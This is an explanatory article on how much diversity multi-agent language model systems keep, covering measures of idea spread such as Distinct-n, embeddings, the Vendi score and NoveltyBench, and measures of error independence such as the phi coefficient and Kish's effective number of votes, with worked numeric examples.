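# How much diversity do multi-agent language model systems keep, and how is it measured?

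## What does it mean for several AI answers to be diverse?

A multi-agent language model system gives the same task to several instances of a language model and uses the answers they return. Each instance is called an agent and has its own prompt, and sometimes its own role, tools or memory. Each complete answer, idea or judgement is called a proposal. The number of different ideas or independent judgements can be much smaller than the number of proposals, and it is harder to count.

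Suppose someone asks ten agents for a research idea on making language models admit when they are unsure, and gets back ten proposals with different titles but only two distinct ideas. Six propose asking the model the same question in several phrasings and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. The other four propose training a small second model to predict when the main one is wrong.

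Generating more answers does not prevent repetition. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a language model to generate 4,000 short seed ideas on each topic. The study converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8 (identical texts score 1). Removing duplicates left only 200 of the 4,000 ideas. Yet expert reviewers in the same study, judging ideas individually, rated the AI ideas as more novel than those from human researchers.

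The figure of 200 is probably too low. The rule discards an idea if it resembles any earlier one, and there can be thousands of those. A high similarity score is also weak evidence that two ideas are the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different embedding model in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 when both answered the same prompt. But even if the true number were ten times higher, half of the 4,000 would be repeats.

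### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An early draw influences the text that follows, so a metaphor that opens with "Time is a thief" will probably go on to describe stealing.

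Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before it turns scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i. Say three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero the program always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

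Sampling tokens at random can still produce the same idea repeatedly, because a model can word one idea in many ways and the idea's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1.0. Plotted in two dimensions, the answers fell mostly into a large region around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, so sampling had varied the wording much more than the comparison.

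### Covering possibilities and checking an answer

People want several answers for two quite different purposes, and the word "diversity" serves for both.

One reason to collect several AI answers is to cover many possibilities, such as research directions, product names or candidate causes of a fault. The relevant property is then spread, meaning how much the proposals differ in content, whether or not they are correct. A dull or mistaken proposal wastes only the time it takes to read. Spread is a property of the whole set, so judging proposals one at a time cannot reveal it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) shows one way to assess the set. It took real papers, reconstructed the context that plausibly preceded each, had models propose ideas from that context, and compared these with the ideas in the papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower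 range of types, and a large share of them combined or synthesised existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields.

The other purpose is to check an answer by a vote, a judge or a second opinion. This works better when the answers' errors are independent, meaning that if the first answer is wrong, the second has a fair chance of being right, or at least of being wrong in a different way.

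Two arguments can look different and still contain the same error. For example, two agents might be asked how many posts a straight 100-metre fence needs, with a post every 10 metres and one at each end. One agent divides 100 by 10 and answers 10. The other imagines walking along the fence, assigns one post to each ten-metre section, and also answers 10. Both leave out the post at the far end, and the right answer is 11, so the second answer adds no support to the first. Agents can also write nearly identical text but make independent errors. This happens when two agents multiply two long numbers by the same method, in nearly the same words, and each occasionally gets a random digit wrong. Two random slips will seldom produce the same wrong product, so agreement between these agents is good evidence that their answer is right.

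In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known method of checking by repetition. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem from one model, ignored the reasoning, and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single greedy solution to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

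Voting relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning, even when it varies, tends to end at the same answer, while faulty reasoning leads to many different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the favourable case, in which the right answer wins the vote even though the model gives it only 30% of the time, because the wrong answers are scattered. The textbook also states that accuracy rises monotonically with the number of samples, but this cannot hold for a question on which one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 50%, and assorted others in the rest, forty samples will contain about 12 votes for the right answer and 20 for the popular wrong one. Drawing more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The samples are statistically independent given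 the question, but they all come from the same skewed distribution.

Those forty samples are excellent for the other purpose. The chance that none of them is right is below one in a million, so a programmer who can test each candidate will almost certainly find a working one. Coverage measures this as the share of tasks on which at least one proposal in the set is correct.

Agents given different prompts can still make the same errors. In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) had three agents decide by majority vote which emotions a text expresses, across nine languages. In one condition, the agents shared a prompt and differed only by random seed. In another, each agent's prompt stressed a different cue (surface wording, context or discourse structure). Varying the prompts raised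 the score from 40.66 to 40.71 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 44.55 to 45.09 with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that changing prompts alone may mostly vary the output while leaving the shared errors in place. But with Qwen, a rule that favoured the most confident agent raised the varied-prompt group's score to 45.12, so the prompts had added some usable information that the majority vote did not use.

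### Who sees what

An agent "sees" a text when it is in the agent's prompt or earlier in the agent's own output. Six arrangements recur in the research, and they differ in what each agent sees and in what happens to the proposals.

| Arrangement | What is in view when a proposal is written | Which proposals count |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parallel runs | The task alone, in the same prompt for every agent | All of them, as a set or as votes |
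| Parallel runs with assigned perspectives | The task and one perspective, different for each agent | All of them |
| Chain that adds | The task and the earlier proposals, with an instruction to write something different | All of them |
| List generation | The task and the items already written in the same output | All items on the list |
| Chain that improves | The task and the earlier version or versions, with an instruction to revise | Usually only the last |
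| Discussion in rounds | The task and what the group has written so far | Usually one joint result at the end |

Self-consistency uses separate parallel runs. Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare the next three rows in one experiment in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*. They took open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds, and had the model first name a set of perspectives, such as ethical implications, psychological impacts and political power. In the parallel condition, each agent received one perspective and wrote one answer without seeing the others. In the chain, the model took up the perspectives one at a time, with all earlier answers in its prompt. For the list, a single agent received every perspective at once and wrote all the answers in one output. All three conditions used the same perspectives and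 the same number of answers, so a difference in spread cannot come from one condition having better prompts.

However, their parallel agents work separately only within a round. The experiment ran for four rounds, and from the second onwards every agent received all the answers from previous rounds and an instruction to avoid repeating them. Only the first round compares fully separate runs with the alternatives, because later rounds combine parallel writing with a chain in which each round adds to the earlier answers.

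Researchers often call any arrangement in which later agents read earlier output "sequential", whether the later agents are meant to add new ideas or improve a draft. A proposal close to its predecessor is a failure when the aim is to add, but is expected when the aim is to improve, since most of a decent draft should survive revision. The emotion study includes a chain meant to improve. The first call labels the text, the second receives the text with the first call's labels and reasoning, and the last receives both earlier outputs and gives the verdict. In the prompted version, these calls have the roles of analyst, critic and calibrator, and the temperature falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 so that early calls can explore and the last one settles. Sequential agents may therefore produce more varied ideas in one study and converge in another, if the first study concerns adding and the second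 revising.

When agents discuss in rounds, measured diversity also depends on which texts are compared. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas such as "The Skeptic" and had them take turns, with each agent able to see the discussion so far. An editor agent or the whole group then condensed the discussion into one research proposal. The team ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and compared the finished proposals, which came from groups that had no contact with each other. This comparison does not measure diversity within a discussion. Chen and colleagues report that the contributions within a discussion can become more varied even while the finished proposals remain similar.

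Any of these arrangements that uses several agents can be homogeneous or heterogeneous. In a homogeneous group, the agents share the same model, prompt and tools, so their answers differ only because of random sampling. Agents in a heterogeneous group differ in model, prompt or tools, for example because they are given different perspectives or run on models from different companies.

### Counting ideas instead of answers

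Ecologists faced the problem of counting diversity long before anyone sampled text from a language model. A wood with 1,000 trees may hold ten species, but if 991 of the trees are oaks, the wood is almost entirely oak. Ecologists therefore use an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the community they observe. Eight equally common species count as eight, while the ten species in the oak wood count as about 1.1 by a standard formula.

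The effective number of answers applies the same idea to AI answers. It is the number of equally common, wholly distinct answers that would have the same spread as the observed set. The ten research proposals from the opening example were split six to four between two ideas, so the same formula gives an effective number of 1.96. If nine agents had proposed one idea and one agent the other, the effective number would be about 1.4, although the plain count of ideas would still be two.

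The time metaphors show why the arrangement matters even to a simple count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the 750 answers compared time to 37 different things, with an effective number of 6.23 over all the comparisons. But 132 of the answers, mainly from five of the fifteen models, generated a list of metaphors although the prompt had asked for one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

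The river accounted for 85.1% of those answers, and ten other comparisons shared the rest, though a value of 1.86 is easily misread as about two metaphors used about equally. Because an effective number reduces a whole distribution to one figure, Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the share of the most common answer.

All of this requires someone to sort the answers into kinds, which is manageable for metaphors but much harder for research proposals that partly overlap. The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), is an effective number calculated from the similarity of each pair of texts, so it doesn't require sorting. For checking, the corresponding measure is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated votes. The two figures can differ for the same pair of texts. For example, the fence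 solutions contain two lines of argument but count as only one independent vote.

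## How is the spread of a set of answers measured?

### Comparing words

The oldest measures of spread compare the words in the answers and need no language model. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the set by the total number of n-grams, so a value near 1 means that the answers seldom repeat a phrase. Self-BLEU measures repetition, so a low value indicates a varied set. It is based on BLEU, a score designed to compare a machine translation with human reference translations. BLEU combines the shares of a text's n-grams, for n from 1 to 4, that also occur in the references. Self-BLEU computes this score for each answer, with the other answers as references, and averages the results.

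The answers "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" each contain three word pairs, two of which they share. Four of the six pairs are therefore distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.67. A simplified Self-BLEU that uses only single words and pairs is 0.71. If "The hours flow past like water" replaces the second answer, the two answers share no words, so Distinct-2 rises to 1 and Self-BLEU falls to 0. Both changes indicate more spread, even though the original answers compared time to two different things and the new pair compares it only to flowing water.

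Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because any long text reuses phrases such as "of the". Chen and colleagues use a version that drops common words and academic boilerplate and gives rare phrases more weight. The result still depends heavily on n. For the same research proposals, from groups of agents organised in five ways, scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.56 with pairs of words and from 0.75 to 0.90 with runs of four, because long phrases rarely recur. With runs of three, the groups without assigned roles scored lowest, but a different kind of group scored lowest on measures of meaning.

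In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU, which measures word overlap, and two similar scores on pairs of answers they had labelled by hand. The scores diverged from human judgement. Word overlap can still catch copied phrases, and Cui and colleagues keep Self-BLEU as a secondary check on a measure of meaning.

### Comparing meanings

Measures of meaning usually start from embeddings. Each embedding is a vector of fixed length (768 numbers for one of the models that Cui and colleagues use, 4,096 for another), and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two vectors a and b by the angle between them:

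cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two answers' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise distance subtracts each pair's similarity from 1 and averages the results over all pairs. It can give a small distance between an answer about the river and one about the flowing hours, which a count of shared words cannot do.

But an average doesn't show how the similarities are distributed across the pairs. Suppose two of three answers are identical and the third is unrelated to both. The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so the mean distance is 0.67. The mean distance is also 0.67 for three answers with no duplicates if every pair has a similarity of one third.

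*The Vendi Score* compares programs that generate candidate molecules. One program was among the most diverse by average distance, even though it had produced several clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Its average was high only because the clusters differed from each other.

The scale is also hard to interpret. A large set of answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas has an average distance of about 0.5. With ten ideas the average is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0.99, so ninety more ideas raise it by only 0.09.

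### Counting answers that differ for the user

NoveltyBench counts kinds of answer instead of using this scale. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, they call the answers functionally equivalent and put them in the same class. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

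The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model as a classifier. A program then goes through a model's answers in order, comparing each with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. It puts the answer into the first class that matches, or opens a new class if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers.

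Twenty models from early 2025 answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and sixteen of them averaged fewer than four classes. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than most of the models' answers.

The count depends on the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs. A single error can create a false class or merge two distinct ones. If the classifier made independent errors on 21% of all comparisons, it would sort ten equivalent answers into about two classes on average, and ten completely different answers into only about five. The real errors must distort the count less than this, because one model in the study averaged 6.74 classes. Small differences between models still deserve little weight.

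distinct_k is also a plain count, which ignores how evenly the answers divide among the classes. The classes could supply an effective number of answers instead, if someone applied the ecologists' formula to their sizes. That would still require a yes or no for every comparison, even where two research proposals share a method and differ in their aim.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng of Princeton University introduced, works directly with degrees of similarity. The first step is to compute the similarity of every pair among the n answers and arrange the results in a square table, the matrix K. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity of answers i and j, and the diagonal contains 1s because every answer is identical to itself. The next step is to divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_n. The score is the exponential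 of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where an eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing.

Each answer's embedding is an arrow of length 1, and each eigenvalue of K/n is the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along one direction. The first direction is the one the arrows have most in common, the second is the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The shares add up to 1, and entropy measures how even they are. The score is the exponential of the entropy. When n answers are unrelated, the n shares are equal and the entropy is ln n, so the score is n, compared with 1 for n identical answers.

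For the set with two identical answers and one unrelated answer, K has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is 0.637, so the Vendi score is exp(0.637), or about 1.89. The ecologists' formula gives the same figure for a wood with two species, one of which has twice as many trees as the other. Whenever any two answers in a set are either identical or unrelated, the Vendi score equals the effective number calculated by sorting the answers into groups.

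When every pair of answers in a set has the same similarity s, K/n has one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and n − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − s)/n. For three answers with a pairwise similarity of 1/3, the eigenvalues are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, and the Vendi score is about 2.70. The score therefore distinguishes this set from the one with the duplicate, which mean distance could not do.

For three answers with a similarity of 0.888, the eigenvalues are 0.925, 0.037 and 0.037, and the score is about 1.37.

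### One similarity, two effective numbers

Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, measured how similar three agents' reasoning was on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. The agents all ran on Qwen2.5-14B, and their prompts gave them the roles of methodical solver, skeptical verifier and concise expert. Each agent wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning per question. An embedding model converted the reasoning into vectors, and the mean similarity between agents was 0.888. Patel also reports an "effective rank" of 2.17 out of a possible 3, and concludes that the group offered roughly two independent chains of reasoning.

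The effective number of 2.17 is much higher than 1.37 mainly because it is defined differently. Patel's effective rank uses the singular values of the embedding matrix itself, which has one row per answer. For vectors of length 1, those singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. Taking square roots enlarges small shares relative to large ones. If every pair has a similarity of 0.888, the shares change from 0.925, 0.037 and 0.037 to 0.713, 0.143 and 0.143, and the effective number becomes 2.22. Patel averages over 100 questions with varying similarities, which would tend to pull the mean slightly below 2.22.

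Other sets of three answers give the following values under the two definitions.

| Three answers | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score | Effective rank as Patel defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair at 0.888 | 0.888 | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 0.33 | 1.89 | 1.97 |
| Every pair at 1/3 | 0.33 | 2.70 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

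The definitions can give opposite rankings of the same two sets. Three closely similar answers are more diverse than two identical answers and an unrelated third by Patel's definition, but less diverse by the Vendi score. The term "effective rank" is also ambiguous, because *The Vendi Score* uses it for its own quantity, calculated from K.

The Vendi score itself comes in several versions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family with a setting, the order q, that controls how much rare items count:

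Vendi score of order q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. The study recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they respond more to rare items, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. An effective number means little without its formula, since the same three answers, with similarities of 0.888, score 1.82 at q = 0.5 and 1.08 at infinite order.

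Neither 1.37 nor 2.17 is a count of independent chains of reasoning. Agents that solve the same problem correctly will write similar things, and in Patel's first run a single agent was right on 82 of the 100 questions, so much of the similarity may come from correct solutions. Patel acknowledges that embeddings of this kind partly confuse similar topics with similar reasoning.

### What changes the score when the ideas stay the same

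The Vendi score rises sharply with the number of answers. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, two answers score 1.75 and sixteen score 7.10. Cui and colleagues found a similar rise when one model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote lists of different lengths. The average score was 1.66 for two answers, 2.70 for four, 4.34 for eight and 6.67 for sixteen. Some of this increase reflects new content, because each additional answer came with its own perspective. Dividing by the number of answers does not make the scores comparable, because the result falls from 0.83 for two answers to 0.42 for sixteen. Cui and colleagues instead compare only sets of the same size. If the sets differ in size, a researcher can draw random subsets of equal size and average their scores.

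The score also depends on the embedding model. Cui and colleagues scored the same lists of sixteen answers with three embedding models and got 6.67, 7.40 and 5.62. Chen and colleagues rescored their proposals with a second embedding model, and the highest of their five scores fell from 8.08 to 5.85.

Comparisons between conditions are more stable than the scores, but they can still change. Chen and colleagues state that their five kinds of group rank in the same order under both models. However, their table shows that the third and fourth places, and only those, swap. Under one model, groups with a mix of senior and junior roles scored 6.08 and groups without roles scored 5.57. Under the other, they scored 4.13 and 4.14.

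In Patel's experiment, using a different embedding model raised the mean similarity from 0.888 to 0.908 and lowered the effective rank from 2.17 to 2.09, although this comparison used only 50 questions.

Shared format can make different ideas look alike. For example, three unrelated proposals might follow one template, with the same headings and stock phrases. If the template accounts for 60% of each vector's squared length, every pair has a similarity of 0.6, and the Vendi score drops from 3 to about 2.15. A change of tone or layout can also make two statements of the same idea look different. Chen and colleagues required every proposal to have a title, a motivation, a hypothesis and a sketch of the method, so that differences in style would not be counted as differences in substance. This is sensible for comparing groups that all use the template, but it makes the scores hard to compare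 with those of free-form answers.

Text length creates a similar problem. The embedding of a long proposal represents the background and technical terms that any proposal on the topic would include, along with the one new idea. Cui and colleagues asked for single sentences, Patel measured passages of up to 128 tokens, and Chen and colleagues measured whole proposals, so a score of 3 is not comparable across the three studies. Patel also found a higher similarity, about 0.90, on a harder set of mathematics problems, and takes it as a sign that agents converge more when problems are difficult. Heavier use of mathematical notation could also raise the similarity.

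The choice of what to compare can matter more than any of these. *The Vendi Score* includes a test on image captions that measured similarity by overlap of words and phrases. Five captions that different people wrote for the same picture scored 4.88 out of 5 on average, which means their wording was almost entirely distinct even though they described the same scene. A measure based on meaning would presumably have given them a much lower score.

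### Which set the score describes

A Vendi score applies to a particular set, such as the contributions to one discussion or the final proposals from many discussions. Researchers can score final proposals separately for each topic or pool all the topics. Chen and colleagues do both in different parts of their paper and get very different scores.

Their main results pool the proposals from all 20 topics. Groups of agents playing first-year PhD students scored 8.08 and groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, a lead of 74% for the students. When the team scored each topic separately and averaged the results, the students scored 2.755 and the experts 2.197, a lead of 25%. Both comparisons are valid, but the pooled score also depends on how much proposals differ between topics, so it falls if a group steers every topic towards the same themes. The 25% lead is more relevant to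 a user who wants varied proposals on one topic.

The pooled figures also show that reading a Vendi score as a number of ideas can be misleading. Sorting the proposals by topic alone would give about 20 kinds, including robotics, neuroscience, fairness and reinforcement learning, but the highest pooled score was 8.08. The score can be this low because even proposals on different topics have substantial similarity under the embedding model. The average similarity in the highest-scoring pool was still 0.69.

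Confusing two sets can produce a ratio with no clear meaning. Chen and colleagues divide the Vendi score by the number of agents in a group, and report that this "utilization ratio" falls from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The Vendi score describes 50 final proposals, one from each of 50 separate discussions on the same topic, so its maximum is 50, not the number of agents in each discussion. The ratio can therefore exceed 1, which a true share of the maximum could not.

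The average score per topic rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. If it had stayed at 3.09, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.44. The figures support the claim that larger groups added little to the variety of final proposals, but they cannot show how much the agents in a group overlapped, because the calculation doesn't use individual agents' ideas.

### Agreement with human judges

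The best evidence that the Vendi score matches people's judgments of diversity in this setting comes from a test in the appendix of the same paper. Chen and colleagues showed five PhD students in AI pairs of proposal sets from different kinds of group, without saying which group had produced which set. Each student judged 100 pairs, choosing the set with the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi score agreed with the majority of the students in 87% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

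Mean pairwise distance agreed with the students in 81% of cases. A third measure, which compares each proposal with the average embedding of its set, agreed in 82%. These results are close because the two measures are essentially the same on different scales. If the embeddings have length 1, the proposals' mean similarity to the average embedding depends only on their mean pairwise similarity and the number of proposals.

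It is less certain that the Vendi score is better than mean distance. If the students all judged the same 100 pairs, as the use of a majority vote suggests, the 87% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The appendix also omits how often the students agreed with each other, which would indicate how much agreement any measure could reach.

The test supports using the score to decide which of two sets is more diverse, at least for research proposals in a common format. It did not check whether a set that scores 8 contains twice as many ideas as one that scores 4, and the pooled results give reason to doubt that it does.

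### Varied answers can be useless or wrong

The students first checked that the proposals were coherent, on topic and plausible. That check was necessary because none of these measures accounts for quality. *The Vendi Score* points out that random noise can receive a high score. Ten strings of random words would also score very high on Distinct-n.

Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their results. The most varied model in their study was Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with an average of 6.74 classes in ten answers. They also calculated a second score, utility, which gives credit only for answers that are both new and good:

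utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i − 1) × new_i × u_i

The sum runs over the k answers in order. Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer opens a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The number p is the chance that the user asks for another answer after reading one, which the researchers set at 0.8. Later answers count for less because fewer users reach them. A model that gave ten equivalent answers of perfect quality would score 2.24 out of 10.

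Llama-3.2-1B scored only 2.81 on this scale. Gemma-2-2B produced fewer classes, an average of 5.66, but had the highest utility of the twenty models, at 4.63.

Utility is closer to what a user wants, but its quality ratings come from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. An attractive answer can get a high rating and still be false, so high utility does not show that the answers are correct.

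When a question has a single right answer, a wide spread of final answers means that many of them are wrong. If five agents name five different cities as the capital of Australia, their answers have the greatest possible spread, and at least four are wrong.

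## How is the independence of errors measured?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for deciding by vote is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters are independent and that each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

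For an odd number of voters n, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over every j above n/2

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a group of five is right 84% of the time, a group of nine 90%, and a group of 25 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and a group of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

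In the theorem, votes are independent if, given the correct alternative, learning that some voters were right does not change the probability that another voter is right. The correct alternative is taken as given because competent voters all lean towards it, so their votes tend to match even if nothing else connects them.

Voters can violate this condition without communicating. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from talking to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will make the same wrong prediction. A theory they all learned can have the same effect. Similarly, agents in separate parallel runs cannot see each other's answers but may share a model, a prompt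 and a misleading document.

Under Condorcet's original jury theorem, 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would have a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this implausible and blame the theorem's independence condition. They replace it with a weaker condition, that voters are independent only once everything that influences several of them is held constant. They prove that under this condition and a revised competence condition, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

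### The error correlation of two models

To measure how far two models are from independence, a researcher gives both the same questions and compares their answers with reference labels, the answers that the study treats as correct. Each model then has an error record, which is a list with a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every question it got right. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two such lists:

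φ = (P_both − P_A P_B) / √(P_A(1 − P_A) P_B(1 − P_B))

P_A and P_B are the shares of questions that models A and B get wrong, and P_both is the share that both get wrong. If the errors were independent, P_both would equal P_A times P_B and phi would be 0.

Suppose each of two models gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four. If both are wrong on 12, phi is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. If they miss exactly the same 20 questions, phi is 1.

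Phi subtracts the overlap that the models' error rates would produce by chance. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two models that are each 80% accurate and err independently are both right on 64% of questions, and so agree on at least that many.

Phi is harder to interpret when one model is much more accurate than the other. If A gets 10% of questions wrong and B gets 40% wrong, phi cannot exceed 0.41, even if B misses every question that A misses. A modest phi between a strong and a weak model can therefore mean that the weak model is wrong whenever the strong one is.

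### How many independent votes a group is worth

The effective number of votes turns these correlations into a count. If r is the mean phi over all pairs in a group of k voters, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies this formula to a panel of nine language models and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Survey statisticians need it because ten people from one village tell them less about a country than ten people from ten villages.

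The Kish formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote's error has variance v, the average error of m independent votes has variance v/m. The average error of k votes whose errors have mean correlation r has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting these two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Five votes with a mean correlation of r = 0.4 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.92, independent votes. Each additional voter with the same correlation raises this effective number by less, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case.

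| Number of votes | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.17 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Ten voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than any number of voters with a correlation of 0.4. When the correlation is negative, a group is worth more independent votes than it has voters. For example, two models that each get 20% of questions wrong, but never the same ones, have an error correlation (phi) of −0.25 and are worth 2.67 independent votes.

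### When some pairs are more alike than others

A mean can hide a cluster of near-copies. To allow for unequal correlations, Kohli also arranges the phi values in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal, and finds its largest eigenvalue, λ_max:

effective votes = k / λ_max

If every pair has the same correlation, λ_max is 1 + (k − 1)r, and the result is the same as before. The calculation is the Vendi score of infinite order, the version suited to detecting duplicates, with error correlations in place of text similarities.

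If three of four models are exact copies and the fourth is independent of them, the mean correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the Kish formula gives 1.6 effective votes. Dividing the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is 3, gives 1.33. The eigenvalue version never gives a higher count than the Kish formula because it measures the strongest shared pattern in the errors, which here comes from the three copies.

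Both figures are below the maximum for these four models. If all four have the same error rate, 1.6 is correct for an equally weighted average, but an average that gives each copy a third of the fourth model's weight is worth two votes. The effective number therefore depends on how the user combines the votes as well as on the models. For Kohli's nine models, the two formulas gave nearly the same result, 2.18 and 2.16, so no cluster dominated the panel.

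### Why separate samples from one model can fail together

The errors of repeated samples from a single model can be strongly correlated across a set of questions, even though the program draws each sample independently.

Suppose a model takes a yes/no test. It is wrong 5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest, so its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 20%.

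If the first sample on a question is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the question is hard, because hard questions produce 16 of the 20 percentage points of error. A second sample has an 80% chance of being wrong on a hard question and a 5% chance on an easy one, so the chance that it is also wrong is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%, compared with 20% for a question picked at random. Both samples are wrong on 13% of questions, whereas independent errors would coincide on 4%. Phi is (0.13 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.56.

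The same calculation works for any pattern of difficulty. If e is the overall error rate, the correlation between two samples' errors is the variance of the error probability across questions, divided by e(1 − e). This correlation is 0 if the model is equally likely to err on every question, and 1 if it always gives the same answer to the same question, as under greedy decoding.

With a correlation of 0.56, ten samples are equivalent to about 1.65 independent votes, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 1.78. A single sample is right 80% of the time, a majority of three 81.5%, and a majority of eleven 80.2%. With unlimited samples, the vote is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one, so it scores 80%, the same as one sample. Eleven independent voters with 80% accuracy would have a correct majority 98.8% of the time.

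Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, build a statistical model on the same principle. Each item has its own probability of receiving a "yes" from the language model, and repeated ratings of the item are independent given that probability. Across items, the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average probability differs between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no, but both groups share a single correlation. Without separate averages, an accurate language model's ratings would appear highly correlated merely because it rates one group yes and the other no.

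They also simulated a majority vote of ten ratings by a model that is right about 86.5% of the time. The vote classified 99.6% of items correctly when the correlation was 0, and 88.5% when it was 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, voting had no advantage over a single rating.

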